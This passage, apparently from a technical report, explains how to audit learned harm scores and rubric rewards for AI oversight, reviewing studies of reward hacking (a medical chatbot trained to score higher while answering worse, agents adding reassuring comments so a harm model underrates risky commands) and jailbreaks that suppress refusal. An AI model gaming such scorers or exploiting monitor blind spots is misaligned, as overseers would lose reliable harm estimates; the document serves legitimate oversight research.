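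Pandit and colleagues also found cases in which the cost model seems to have responded to wording instead of meaning. For example, it gave an unsafe score of 0.70 to a refusal that called social engineering dangerous and unethical. These cases were selected, so they don't show how often this happens. Their own cost model is trained only on safe/unsafe labels and agrees with human judgments about 92 percent of the time. However, the labels count any information that could help someone do harm as unsafe, whatever the user intended, and they don't grade severity. Training on these labels avoids forced rankings, but the resulting score is further from the probability of harm times its severity.

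*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) tested image classifiers that learned their concepts from a vision-language model instead of from experts. The model's labels could differ noticeably from the experts', even when experts had written the descriptions of the concepts. A classifier's accuracy at predicting the concepts was also only loosely related to other measures of the concepts' quality, including leakage. SafetyAnalyst's models also learned from model-written labels, so high agreement with those labels wouldn't show that its harm estimates are right.

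### Tests an auditor can run

The most direct test is to vary an action's value while holding its harm fixed. An auditor could take action A and change only how many developers are waiting for the result, so that the action saves 80 hours instead of 20. The database, the command and the connected services stay the same, so H should stay at 16.

Suppose H falls to 10 hours instead, a drop of 0.1 hours for each additional hour of value. Under V − λH with λ at 1, every hour of value counts as 1.1 hours, which is a modest error. The effect is more serious under a hard limit of 10 hours on H, because action A would pass once it was expected to save 80 hours.

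A judge model's estimates vary from run to run, so one pair of actions is weak evidence. If repeated estimates for the same action have a standard deviation of 3 hours, 100 pairs would measure the average shift with a standard error of about 0.4 hours. Someone who knows the systems should confirm that each edit leaves the harm unchanged. For example, restructuring a larger database might save more time but also break more services, and H should then rise.

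The auditor should also change the harm while holding the value fixed, because an H that was always 16 would pass the first test. Other edits can test for suspected leaks, for example by stating that the user did or didn't ask for the action, or by adding alarming words to a harmless command.

If editing actions is impractical, an auditor can apply Li and Chaturvedi's method to past logs. The auditor takes actions that experts consider equally harmful and checks whether H agrees less with the experts when an action's value is out of line with its harm. This requires expert ratings of both value and harm.

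The auditor still needs to compare H with outcomes, but should do so separately for high-value and low-value actions. Suppose 10,000 approved actions each have a 2 percent chance of causing an outage, and the pipeline logs 1.5 percent for the high-value half and 2.5 percent for the low-value half. It predicts 200 outages in total, and about 200 happen, so the estimate looks well calibrated. But it predicts 75 outages in the high-value half, where about 100 happen (2.9 standard deviations too many), and 125 in the low-value half, where about 100 happen.

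These results apply only to the model that the auditor tested. In Sunkavalli's study, a judge's average score shifted with all five changes of version, by as much as 133 points on a scale of 1,000. A similar shift in H would change which actions pass a fixed limit, even if the new version ranked them in the same order. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, while detecting the smallest took about 100 essays. An operator could keep a similar set of actions with known harm and re-score it at every update.

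## What happens when a model is trained against the score

An audit of logged actions shows how well H performs on the actions agents propose today. If developers also use the score as a training reward, agents learn to propose whatever raises it, including actions the score overrates, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Suppose the harm model underrates a risky database command when it includes a reassuring comment. Agents trained without this reward might add such a comment to one command in a hundred, but an agent trained to maximise V − λH could learn to add one every time.

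Separate estimates don't remove this pressure, because training needs a single reward and developers have to combine the estimates to produce it. Most of the research on combining them is about chatbots whose answers a judge model scores against a rubric.

### How easy criteria make up for a missed one

In *additive scoring*, the judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

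R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a parent asks about a newborn with a fever, and an invented rubric has six criteria for the answer. Sending the parent to emergency care has a weight of 10. Covering warning signs, fluids, medicine doses, thermometers and common causes has a weight of 3 for each topic. An answer that gives the referral and the warning signs scores 13/25, or 0.52. An answer that leaves out the referral and covers everything else scores 15/25, or 0.60.

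This is *compensation*, making up for a failure on one component by doing well on others. It isn't always a fault, since V − λH is also additive and is designed to let action A's 20 hours of value make up for 16 hours of expected harm. But training makes compensation more dangerous because some points are much easier to earn than others. A chatbot can mention fluids in every answer without any clinical judgment, but it needs that judgment to work out which babies need a hospital.

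### A medical chatbot that scored higher and answered worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests what additive scoring does to medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, for 300 steps. At each step, the model wrote eight answers to each of 64 prompts, a judge scored the answers against long rubrics, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. They ran each version of the experiment three times.

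The researchers measured the result in two ways on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. *Coverage* is the score on criteria specific to each conversation, which resemble the criteria used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on and the researchers kept out of training. One such criterion is whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in other text.

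Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Published work usually reports only coverage, so this model would have looked like an improvement. When the researchers repeated the training and saved the model every 50 steps, most of the fall in appropriateness had happened by the first checkpoint.

After training, the model's answers were about four times as long. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the model replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria for that conversation. One was that the emergency referral shouldn't be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

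A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied the physicians' criteria. It agreed with physicians almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 against an average of 0.65), but it did worse on criteria about complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). Further support for the finding comes from two judge models that compared answers without seeing any rubric. They preferred the untrained model in 66 and 94 percent of the pairs on which they had a consistent preference.

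The researchers could also see the problem before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, and recommending a needless high-risk test changed it by 0.3. Neither edit made a clear difference, since paraphrasing an answer changed the reward by 1.1. An auditor could run the same test on an oversight pipeline's score before anyone trains an agent against it.

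### Grouping the criteria or scoring them together

One way to limit compensation is *grouped scoring*, which counts a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them. In the fever example, the referral and the warning signs could form one group with a weight of 13, and the other four criteria could form a second group with a weight of 12. The answer with the referral still scores 0.52, but the one without it falls from 0.60 to 0.48.

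The researchers' method, ProRubric, has a language model sort each rubric's criteria into two to five groups and rewrite each group as a short description ending with a failure clause, for example that the answer fails if it presents an emergency as non-urgent. The alternative is *holistic scoring*, in which the judge reads all the criteria and gives one overall score. The table compares these rewards on Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-8B.

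| Reward used in training | Appropriateness, 4B | Coverage, 4B | Appropriateness, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 62.5 |
| Additive | 26.0 | 32.1 | 29.5 |
| Grouped, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 40.9 |
| Grouped and rewritten (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 | 45.8 |
| Holistic | 36.7 | 34.9 | 47.6 |

The additive, original-wording and holistic rewards use the same criteria, so the differences between them come from how each reward combines the verdicts. This is a strong reason to think that how the scores are combined matters as much as having separate scores. A developer can show an auditor a long list of sensible criteria and still add up the verdicts in a way that makes the model worse.

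The results don't show that an all-or-nothing rule is best. ProRubric and holistic scoring did about equally well, and a version of ProRubric that gave partial credit within each group reached 36.3. None of these rewards scores each criterion alone and adds up the results. Putting every criterion into a single group gave similar appropriateness (36.9) but lower coverage. With that single group, all eight answers to a prompt received the same reward in about two thirds of cases, so those cases provided no training signal.

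None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level either. ProRubric still adds up its groups, so passing one group can compensate for failing another. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, it sorted 32 criteria into four groups with a total weight of 233, of which the group for recognising an emergency has 59. An answer that failed only that group would still earn 75 percent of the reward.

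The damage also depends on the task. Additive scoring lowered a more general measure of appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved. In science, neither holistic scoring nor grouping with the original wording recovered more than 3.2 of the lost points, whereas ProRubric recovered 7.5. For requests that call for an exhaustive survey of a topic, additive scoring did slightly better than ProRubric, because those users want breadth.

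### Length, judges and other explanations

Long answers were the most visible change, but length seems to explain little of the appropriateness score. When the researchers halved the maximum answer length, the additive model's answers became 42 percent shorter, and appropriateness rose only from 26.0 to 27.1.

They also checked whether the result depended on the judge. GPT-5.6-luna, a model from a different developer, gave much lower scores but ranked eleven versions of the model in nearly the same order. It scored the untrained model at 33.7, the additive one at 14.4, and the grouped and holistic ones between 20 and 23.

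A KL penalty, a common defence against reward hacking, discourages a model from drifting away from its original behaviour. A weak penalty left appropriateness below 28. A strong one raised it to 49.3, but coverage fell to 28.4, so the model had learned little. ProRubric kept a clear lead under weaker penalties, but under the strongest its lead was 4.3 points, short of the 5 that the researchers had predicted.

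Tripling the weight of the critical criteria and removing those about formatting left appropriateness at 25.3. If the model were simply giving up critical points for easy ones, heavier weights should have helped. Much of the harm may instead come from material that no criterion penalises. The trained model can earn the points for mentioning the hospital while burying that advice under several pages of other information.

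The other check was to train the model to imitate a set of good answers, without any reward. The resulting model scored 66.3 on appropriateness, higher than the untrained model and the models trained on each reward in the table, and its overall HealthBench score was about the same as ProRubric's. Performance fell elsewhere, including a 12-point drop on difficult science questions for the larger model. Still, developers who have good examples may not need to train against a score.

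The developers of the medical model KMed-31B compared additive and holistic scoring on their own data and found a similar split. After 200 steps, additive scoring was ahead on both benchmarks, but holistic scoring was ahead after adjusting for answer length.

| Benchmark | Additive, raw | Holistic, raw | Additive, length-adjusted | Holistic, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 56.2 | 50.5 | 3.8 | 31.9 |
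| HealthBench Professional | 68.3 | 64.1 | 44.6 | 53.5 |

With additive scoring, the answers grew to about twice the length and met 89.6 percent of the positive criteria, compared with 72.9 percent for holistic scoring. The developers attribute this to the additive reward, which keeps rising as an answer covers more points, while a judge's overall impression eventually stops improving. They chose holistic scoring for their model. Their comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a length adjustment lowers the score of any long answer, regardless of quality. The Qwen experiment partly addresses this problem, since its additive model did badly on the physicians' criteria even when its answers were shorter.

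### The case for scoring criteria one at a time

Gunjal and colleagues also found that holistic scoring beat a fixed weighted sum, but they consider the sum easier to interpret and leave the choice to the people building the system. In their weighted sum, an essential criterion has a weight of 1.0 and an optional one 0.3, so meeting four optional criteria adds more to the score than meeting one essential criterion. They report their medical results as overall HealthBench scores, which can rise while appropriateness falls.

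Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rubric Curriculum RL* that holistic scoring, which merges judgments on many criteria into one number, makes it hard to identify during training which part of an answer earned the reward. In their method, a frozen copy of the original model compares answers in pairs, one criterion at a time. An answer's reward on a criterion is the share of comparisons it wins. Every 100 training steps, they add a new criterion and give it half the total weight.

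On a test of short fiction, the resulting model beat the original in 73.9 percent of comparisons, while a model trained on a judge's single score for the whole rubric won 57.5 percent. That judge's scores kept rising during training, but the win rate did not consistently improve. Motwani and colleagues' method improved on the original model by 25.4 percent on the HealthBench questions with physician-consensus criteria.

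The reward is still a weighted sum, so scoring criteria separately and adding them doesn't always lead to a collapse. But the method also replaces absolute scores with comparisons and keeps changing the target, and either change could explain the gains. The result is therefore better evidence against training for a long time on one fixed score than for additive scoring.

In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe criterion-by-criterion rewards as more interpretable and less prone to over-optimisation than ordinary single-score reward models. However, their results show that a rubric's weights can be misleading about how much each criterion really influences the reward. That influence is the criterion's weight times its *gain*, which they measure as the difference between the judge's average score for answers that meet the criterion and its average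 for answers that don't.

With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains averaged about 22 points, with a standard deviation of about 9. A criterion whose gain was one standard deviation above the average therefore had roughly 2.5 times the influence of one whose gain was one standard deviation below, even though their weights were equal. The judge ranked pairs of answers correctly 99.0 percent of the time when the unequal gains favoured the better answer, and 86.4 percent of the time when they favoured the worse one.

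The same thing can happen to λ. If a judge's harm scores hardly differ between safe and dangerous actions, harm has little influence on the decision, however large the published weight. Rescaling the scores doesn't reliably fix this. When Fan and colleagues used the true labels to give every criterion the same gain, the share of answer groups that the judge ranked perfectly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent, partly because rescaling a weak signal also magnifies its noise. Limiting how much any one criterion could contribute to the difference between two answers worked better.

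### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI combined separate scores differently when it trained GPT-5, its main model of 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe two reward models that each give a score from 0 to 1. The safety score s is 1 for an answer that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and somewhere between for borderline, less severe ones. The helpfulness score h is high if the answer does what the user asked, or if it declines clearly and offers useful alternatives. The reward is the product:

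r = h × s

With this method, called *multiplicative scoring*, a safety score of zero makes the whole reward zero, however helpful the answer is. The table compares it with two ways of adding the scores, using invented answers to a question whose answer could be put to dangerous use.

| Answer | h | s | h + s | h + 2s | h × s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
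| Detailed, borderline answer | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| Safe overview | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 0.10 |

The product scores the dangerous instructions at zero, but it ranks the borderline answer above the safe overview. A safety score of 0.5 halves the reward, so an answer can make up for it by being more than twice as helpful. The sum that counts safety double is stricter here and ranks even the bare refusal above the borderline answer. Multiplying therefore prevents helpfulness from making up for poor safety only when the safety score is zero. OpenAI may be content with that, since it reserves the middle of the scale for minor violations, but an organisation that wants to rule out borderline answers also needs a minimum safety score.

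The veto also depends on the safety model detecting the danger. If it scored the dangerous instructions 0.15 instead of 0, their reward would be 0.15, which is more than the bare refusal would get. A model in training will tend to find such mistakes if they exist.

The product's clearest advantage is its small reward for safety alone. A bare refusal earns 88 percent as much as a safe overview under h + 2s but only 25 percent as much under the product, so the product gives the model much more to gain from finding a safe way to help.

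To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI model. They trained one with traditional safety training, which rewards a model for correctly complying or refusing, and the other with the new method. Both versions had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same data. They then sampled four answers from each version to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use.

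According to an automated grader, the new version was safer when the user's intent was unclear, and about as safe overall when the intent was plainly harmless or plainly malicious. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, because it offered warnings and alternatives where the other version simply refused. Its unsafe answers also tended to be less severe.

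Human reviewers compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. They rated 90 percent of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87 percent of the other version's. The new version's answers also received the worst safety rating a third less often. Reviewers found the new version more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 percent.

This is good evidence for the whole method, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the multiplication. The new version also learned from different example answers, which taught it to give partial help, and its reward counted useful alternatives as helpful. Training another version with the same changes, but with a sum instead of the product, would have shown how much the multiplication contributed.

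OpenAI's earlier method did use a sum. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), a language model estimates the probability that simple statements about an answer are true, for example that it refuses, or that it criticises the user. The total reward is

R = R_helpful + Σ wᵢφᵢ

where R_helpful comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness and φᵢ is mostly the estimated probability of statement i. The researchers fitted the weights so that, on generated examples, an ideal answer would outscore a flawed one by at least 1 point. Nothing in the formula guarantees that margin for other answers, and a high enough helpfulness score can outweigh any fixed safety penalty.

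Even so, the method worked well in 2024. In a human evaluation, 97.3 percent of the trained model's answers contained no disallowed content, and it refused 3.0 percent of the requests it should have answered. For a model trained on human safety labels, 100 percent of answers contained no disallowed content, but it refused 15.3 percent of the requests it should have answered. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account for general readers, presents the product as a step forward from these rule-based rewards but doesn't report a direct comparison.

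### Keeping a harm estimate out of training

Once H is part of a reward, a low H is weaker evidence of safety. The agent may have become less harmful, or it may have learned to write commands whose harm the model underestimates. Suppose the harm model estimates 5 hours of harm for a kind of command whose true expected harm is 30 hours. If these are 1 percent of the commands agents write, the average H is too low by 0.25 hours. If training raises their share to 40 percent, the average is too low by 10 hours, even though the harm model hasn't changed. A calibration audit done before training would no longer apply.

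In the Qwen experiment, the measured effect of additive training depended heavily on the judge. Doubao-mini provided the training rewards. Doubao-lite, from the same family, applied the physicians' criteria and found that additive training had lowered appropriateness by 8.2 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the same answers and found a fall of 28.1 points. The share of the physicians' criteria on which Doubao-lite passed an answer that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed rose from 27.5 percent before training to about 45 percent after. The model had apparently learned to write answers that satisfied one family of judges more than others.

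Rule-based rewards show a similar pattern. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that their automated safety measure overlaps with the training signal and may share its errors, so they also used outside classifiers. On unsafe prompts from public chatbot logs, the share of safe answers by their own measure was 69 percent without the rules and 96 percent with them. According to Llama Guard, a classifier from outside OpenAI, the shares were 86 and 95 percent, an improvement about a third as large. Part of the difference may be that Llama Guard is more lenient, which left less room for improvement.

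An audit should include at least one harm estimate that played no part in training. Testing on new prompts isn't enough if the model that scores them was also used in training. For the same reason, an auditor can conclude less from constrained training when the result is checked with the cost model used in that training. The held-out estimate should be based on different labels and preferably come from a different family of models. Yuan and colleagues did something close to this when they asked human reviewers to judge safety without showing them the policy used in training.

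Developers will be tempted to train on the held-out estimate too, since it measures something they want. In the Qwen experiment, adding one criterion that rewarded answers for staying on topic and suiting the user raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with additive scoring and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. The researchers leave this criterion out of their method because it is nearly the same as the physicians' criteria. Developers may reasonably decide the improvement is worth having, but they then need a new measure for the audit.

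Repeatedly selecting models by a held-out estimate can make the estimate unreliable, even if no one trains on it. Suppose developers produce 20 versions of an agent, each with a true expected harm of 10 hours per action. If the held-out estimates have independent errors of 2 hours, the version with the lowest estimate will appear to have an expected harm of about 6.3 hours. An auditor who is given that figure for the released version should ask how many versions the developers tried and measure the chosen one again with fresh data.

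## What an auditor can learn from a single score

Supporters of the composite score can reply that it is auditable too. An auditor can submit test cases and compare their scores. With access to the network, an auditor can also look for information about harm in its internal calculations.

### Comparing cases that differ only in harm

Suppose an auditor submits two versions of action A, the database restructuring. They are identical except that one has a 2 percent chance of causing an 800-hour outage and the other has a 3 percent chance. If the pipeline has learned V − λH, the value cancels when the auditor subtracts one score from the other:

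(V − λH₁) − (V − λH₂) = λ(H₂ − H₁)

The true expected harms are 16 and 24 hours. If the scores are +4 and −4, the auditor knows that 8 more hours of harm lowered the score by 8. But very different pipelines would produce the same scores.

| | Accurate | Half the harm, double the weight | Value and harm both 15 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| V | 20 | 20 | 35 |
| H at 2 percent | 16 | 8 | 31 |
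| H at 3 percent | 24 | 12 | 39 |
| Scores | +4 and −4 | +4 and −4 | +4 and −4 |

For 1,000 of the 2 percent actions, the three pipelines predict 16,000, 8,000 and 31,000 hours of damage. An auditor who sees only the scores can't tell which of these predictions to compare with the incident record.

The pair does reveal the *effective weight* on harm, which is how far the score falls for each hour of actual harm. It is 1 in all three pipelines, so they all make the same decisions, and nothing else matters as long as the rule stays the same. If somebody added a 10-hour limit on H, the pipeline that halves the harm estimate would allow action A and the other two would block it.

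An auditor can also use effective weights to compare types of action. If an hour of harm lowers the score by 1 for databases but only by 0.4 for software packages, the pipeline gives less weight to the same amount of harm when it comes from packages. The auditor still wouldn't know whether the pipeline underestimates the harm from packages or learned from reviewers who worry less about them.

Many learned scores aren't in hours, but the auditor can still find the effective weight by adding a pair of actions that differ only in value. If 8 more hours of harm lower the score by 0.4 and 8 more hours of saved work raise it by 0.2, the effective weight on harm relative to saved work is 2, whatever the score's units. If the pipeline reveals only verdicts, the auditor can raise the hours saved until a blocked action passes.

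The auditor could try to estimate the level of harm by including a harmless version of action A, such as the same restructuring on a throwaway copy of the database. If the pipeline puts that version's harm at zero, its score differs from action A's by λH. But that difference is 16 for both the accurate pipeline and the one that halves the harm and doubles the weight. To separate H from λ, the auditor would need a published λ, and nobody sets one for a composite score.

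Measuring how often a pipeline allows harmful actions requires none of these assumptions. Suppose an auditor submits 200 dangerous actions, each with a safe twin, and the pipeline allows 10 of the dangerous ones. Its miss rate is 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 9 percent. The safe twins show whether the miss rate is low only because the pipeline blocks nearly everything. The test provides good evidence about the kinds of harm in the test set, but little evidence about harms the auditor didn't think to include.

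### Making pairs that differ in nothing else

A paired test can mislead if the two cases differ in more than the attribute being tested. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for reward models. Comparing existing answers that differ in tone is unreliable because, for example, the negative ones may also contain more typos. Asking a language model to change each answer's tone is better, but the rewrite may also fix typos. *RATE* therefore rewrites each answer twice, first to change the tone and then to change it back, and compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original.

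Suppose a language model rewrites a safe command as a dangerous one and also tidies the command's comments. The danger lowers the score by 8 and the tidying raises it by 3, so the auditor sees a fall of only 5. If the model then rewrites the dangerous version to make it safe again, the comments stay tidy, so the scores of the two rewrites differ by 8, the effect of the danger alone.

Reber and colleagues prove that this method gives the right average effect if the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and contribute to the score independently of the attribute. They also show that these side effects can change scores. When they changed the sentiment of a set of answers and then changed it back, the scores from the reward model ArmoRM didn't return to their original values. If the attribute is harm, though, the side effects may differ by direction. A language model asked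 to make a command more dangerous might add a warning or soften the danger, but there is no reason to expect either side effect when it makes a command safer.

The auditor also has to decide whether a difference in scores is large enough to matter. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that needs only the scores. The test converts the gap between a better and a worse answer into a confidence, σ(r⁺ − r⁻), and measures how far that confidence drops under ten kinds of realistic change, including noise in the user's request and differences in the answer's style. A reward model fails only if the drop is statistically significant and larger than a margin the user chooses.

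An auditor could apply the same test to pairs of safe and dangerous actions, to see whether the preference for the safe one holds after rewording. Suppose that over 400 pairs, rewording lowers confidence by 0.04 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The fall is almost certainly real (t = 4), but the auditor might accept it because it is only a fifth of a standard deviation.

### Looking for harm inside the scorer

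A reward model converts text into lists of numbers, called activations, and updates them layer by layer. The score is a weighted sum of the final list plus a constant, r = w·h + b, where h is the list, w is the weights and b is the constant. An auditor with access to the network can search the activations for information about harm in several ways.

A *linear probe* is another weighted sum of the activations. The auditor fits its weights to labelled examples and leaves the network unchanged. If the labels record which actions caused outages, the probe learns to predict outages from what the network already computes.

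A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few at a time. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, shows how this splits up the score:

r ≈ Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ) + constant

Here dᵢ is a pattern and fᵢ is how strongly it is present. For example, a pattern that appears mainly in dangerous commands lowers action A's score by 6 if its strength in A is 2 and w·dᵢ is −3. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds such a dictionary into the reward model. *SAFER* (2025) uses one to find safety-related patterns in an existing reward model, then tests those patterns by using them to corrupt or clean up the preference data. Nadaf's library includes the method, but Nadaf had not yet used it to break down a reward.

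*Attribution* divides the score among the parts of the network. Each layer adds to the list that becomes h, so the score is exactly the sum of the layers' contributions plus constants. Nadaf found that these contributions were a poor guide to which parts mattered. Nadaf measured how much a part mattered by *activation patching*, which replaces that part's activations with those from a different answer and lets the rest of the network run.

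Nadaf compared each component's contribution to the score with the effect of patching it, in ArmoRM and in a Skywork model that produces a single score. For one pair of answers that differed in helpfulness, a component in Skywork's last layer made the largest contribution, 5.60 points, but patching it barely changed the score. Patching a component in the first layer changed the score by 30.31 points. Across 64 components, the correlation between contribution and patching effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. On the safety pairs, it was close to zero for both models.

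Each average covers only three pairs of answers, so the exact figures mean little. But the mismatch makes sense, because other parts of the network can compensate for a change in a late layer, while a change in an early layer affects every later calculation. A large patching effect in the first layer therefore doesn't show that this layer handles helpfulness.

Attribution also did not reveal a separate safety component in Skywork. The ten largest contributors were mostly the same for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity, with an average overlap of 0.88. In ArmoRM, which has separate outputs for 19 attributes, the average overlaps were between 0.50 and 0.58.

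### Two goals in the same neurons

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, by Tanwar and Atanasova, studies in more detail how a single score mixes value and harm. They trained six small language models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families as reward models, using the helpfulness comparisons in the HH-RLHF dataset, its harmlessness comparisons, or both. They trained each combination of model and data three times, which produced 54 reward models. The table shows their average accuracy, in percent, on four of the 25 test tasks.

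| Task | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring the better answer to an ordinary request | 95.6 | 15.9 | 94.2 |
| Preferring a refusal of a dangerous request | 0.2 | 95.8 | 41.6 |
| Preferring a refusal of an offensive request | 18.7 | 99.0 | 87.0 |
| Preferring an answer to a safe request that sounds dangerous | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 |

The mixed models kept nearly all the ability to judge ordinary answers but lost more than half the ability to recognise when to refuse dangerous requests. Tanwar and Atanasova summarise such losses with a measure called retention. Retention is the share of cases that the mixed model judged correctly, out of those that at least one specialised model judged correctly. It averaged 57 percent on the helpfulness tasks and 62 percent on the harmlessness tasks.

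These averages probably exaggerate the conflict. Retention counts everything that either specialised model got right, including lucky guesses. On Focus, a task where a model picks the one good answer out of four, retention was 25 percent, no better than guessing. The specialised models were also weak there, at 21 and 37 percent accuracy. The losses on dangerous requests are more convincing evidence of a conflict, because the harmlessness model could clearly do that task.

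To find the cause, Tanwar and Atanasova identified the 10 percent of neurons that were most active on each goal's data. The helpfulness and harmlessness models shared about half of these neurons, compared with 30 percent in a random baseline with the same proportion from each layer. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons that belonged to only one goal lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

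They then copied the shared neurons' activations from each specialised model into the mixed one. A task scored +1 if both copies changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. The average on harmlessness tasks was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for randomly chosen neurons, so the same neurons seem to carry incompatible information depending on the goal. The evidence is much weaker on helpfulness tasks, where the average was −0.04, compared with +0.09 for randomly chosen neurons.

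The experiment shows that training one score on both goals can tangle them together, so that an auditor finds no separate set of neurons for harm, but it doesn't show that this always happens. The largest model tested had 1.7 billion parameters, while the Skywork and ArmoRM models that Nadaf examined have 8 billion. On held-out HH-RLHF comparisons, the mixed SmolLM2 models trailed the specialised ones by about 6 points at the smallest size, 4 at the middle size and 1 at the largest, so limited capacity may explain some of the conflict. The GPT-2 models showed no such trend. Because every model learned from the same dataset, the conflict could also reflect how its annotators judged harmlessness.

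### Reading several qualities from one network

A combination of many neurons may be specific to harm even if no single neuron is. The five heads of *Multi-Head ProbeRM* are linear probes, which combine many neurons, but none of the five measures harm. Wang and colleagues fitted them on 9,400 pairs of answers.

The version with 8 billion parameters picked the better answer 68.1 percent of the time on average across four benchmarks, compared with 62.5 percent for the single-score model it was built on. Most of this gain seems to come from the teacher models' ratings, since a single probe trained to predict the average of the five ratings reached 67.0 percent. With 4 billion parameters, the five probes and the single probe were almost equal, at 66.0 and 65.9 percent. Reporting the qualities separately did not reduce accuracy in these tests.

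To test what the probes measure, Wang and colleagues had a language model damage one quality at a time in 200 good answers, and people checked the edits. For each quality, the matching probe's score fell the most on average. Edits that made answers less accurate, for example, lowered the accuracy score by 0.15 on its scale from 1 to 5 and the other scores by 0.06 to 0.11. But edits that made answers less clear lowered the accuracy score by 0.63, about four times as much. These edits may have been more severe. Still, an auditor couldn't assume that an answer with a low accuracy score was inaccurate.

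Wang and colleagues describe the scores as causally faithful, but their experiment changes the answers, so it tests what the probes respond to, not how the network uses the information. Each probe affects the reward in their finished system only because they replaced the original score with the probes' average. An auditor who attaches similar probes to somebody else's composite score has no guarantee that what the probes measure affects that score.

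### Harm that the network detects but the decision ignores

A probe can predict harm accurately from information that the decision never uses. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this happens in chatbots. The paper identifies one direction in a model's activations that tracks whether a request is harmful and another that tracks whether the model will refuse. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, weakened the refusal signal while the activations still indicated that the request was harmful.

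The harmfulness signal can work better than a purpose-built detector. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that a classifier based on this signal was 75 percent accurate on persuasive jailbreaks of the model Qwen2, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3.

To show that the two signals have different effects, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction usually left it at "No". The second result is weaker evidence than the first because pushing along the refusal direction also makes words like "No" more likely, so the model might have kept giving that answer even if its judgment had changed.

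In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested what a refusal depends on by copying parts of a model's internal state between the requests in 42 matched pairs. The model was OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Copying 16 directions related to morality reproduced 66 percent of the full copy's effect on the model's moral judgments but only 24 percent of its effect on refusal. Copying a single harm direction reproduced 33 percent of the effect on refusal. With so few pairs, a related measure of the gap between judgment and refusal was not statistically significant.

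Another of Reblitz-Richardson's experiments shows more clearly how a probe could mislead an auditor. Removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3 cut its refusal rate from 25 percent to zero. The model's accuracy on moral judgments barely changed, and a probe for moral content was still 100 percent accurate. An auditor who relied on that probe would not have noticed that the model had stopped refusing.

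Other models may work differently. In Llama 3.1, refusal seemed to depend on moral content in general, and the result for Qwen2.5 was inconclusive. These experiments also involved chatbots, so they show what could happen in a composite score but not how often it happens.

An auditor can test whether the decision uses a signal by changing the signal. Suppose a probe on a composite scorer estimates action A's expected harm at 16 hours. The auditor shifts the activations until the probe's estimate is 24 hours, then lets the network finish its calculation with the command unchanged. If the score falls from +4 to −4, the decision uses this signal. If the score stays at +4, the decision may not use the signal, or the network may hold the same information elsewhere. The shift can also produce activations that never occur naturally, so the result may not apply to real actions.

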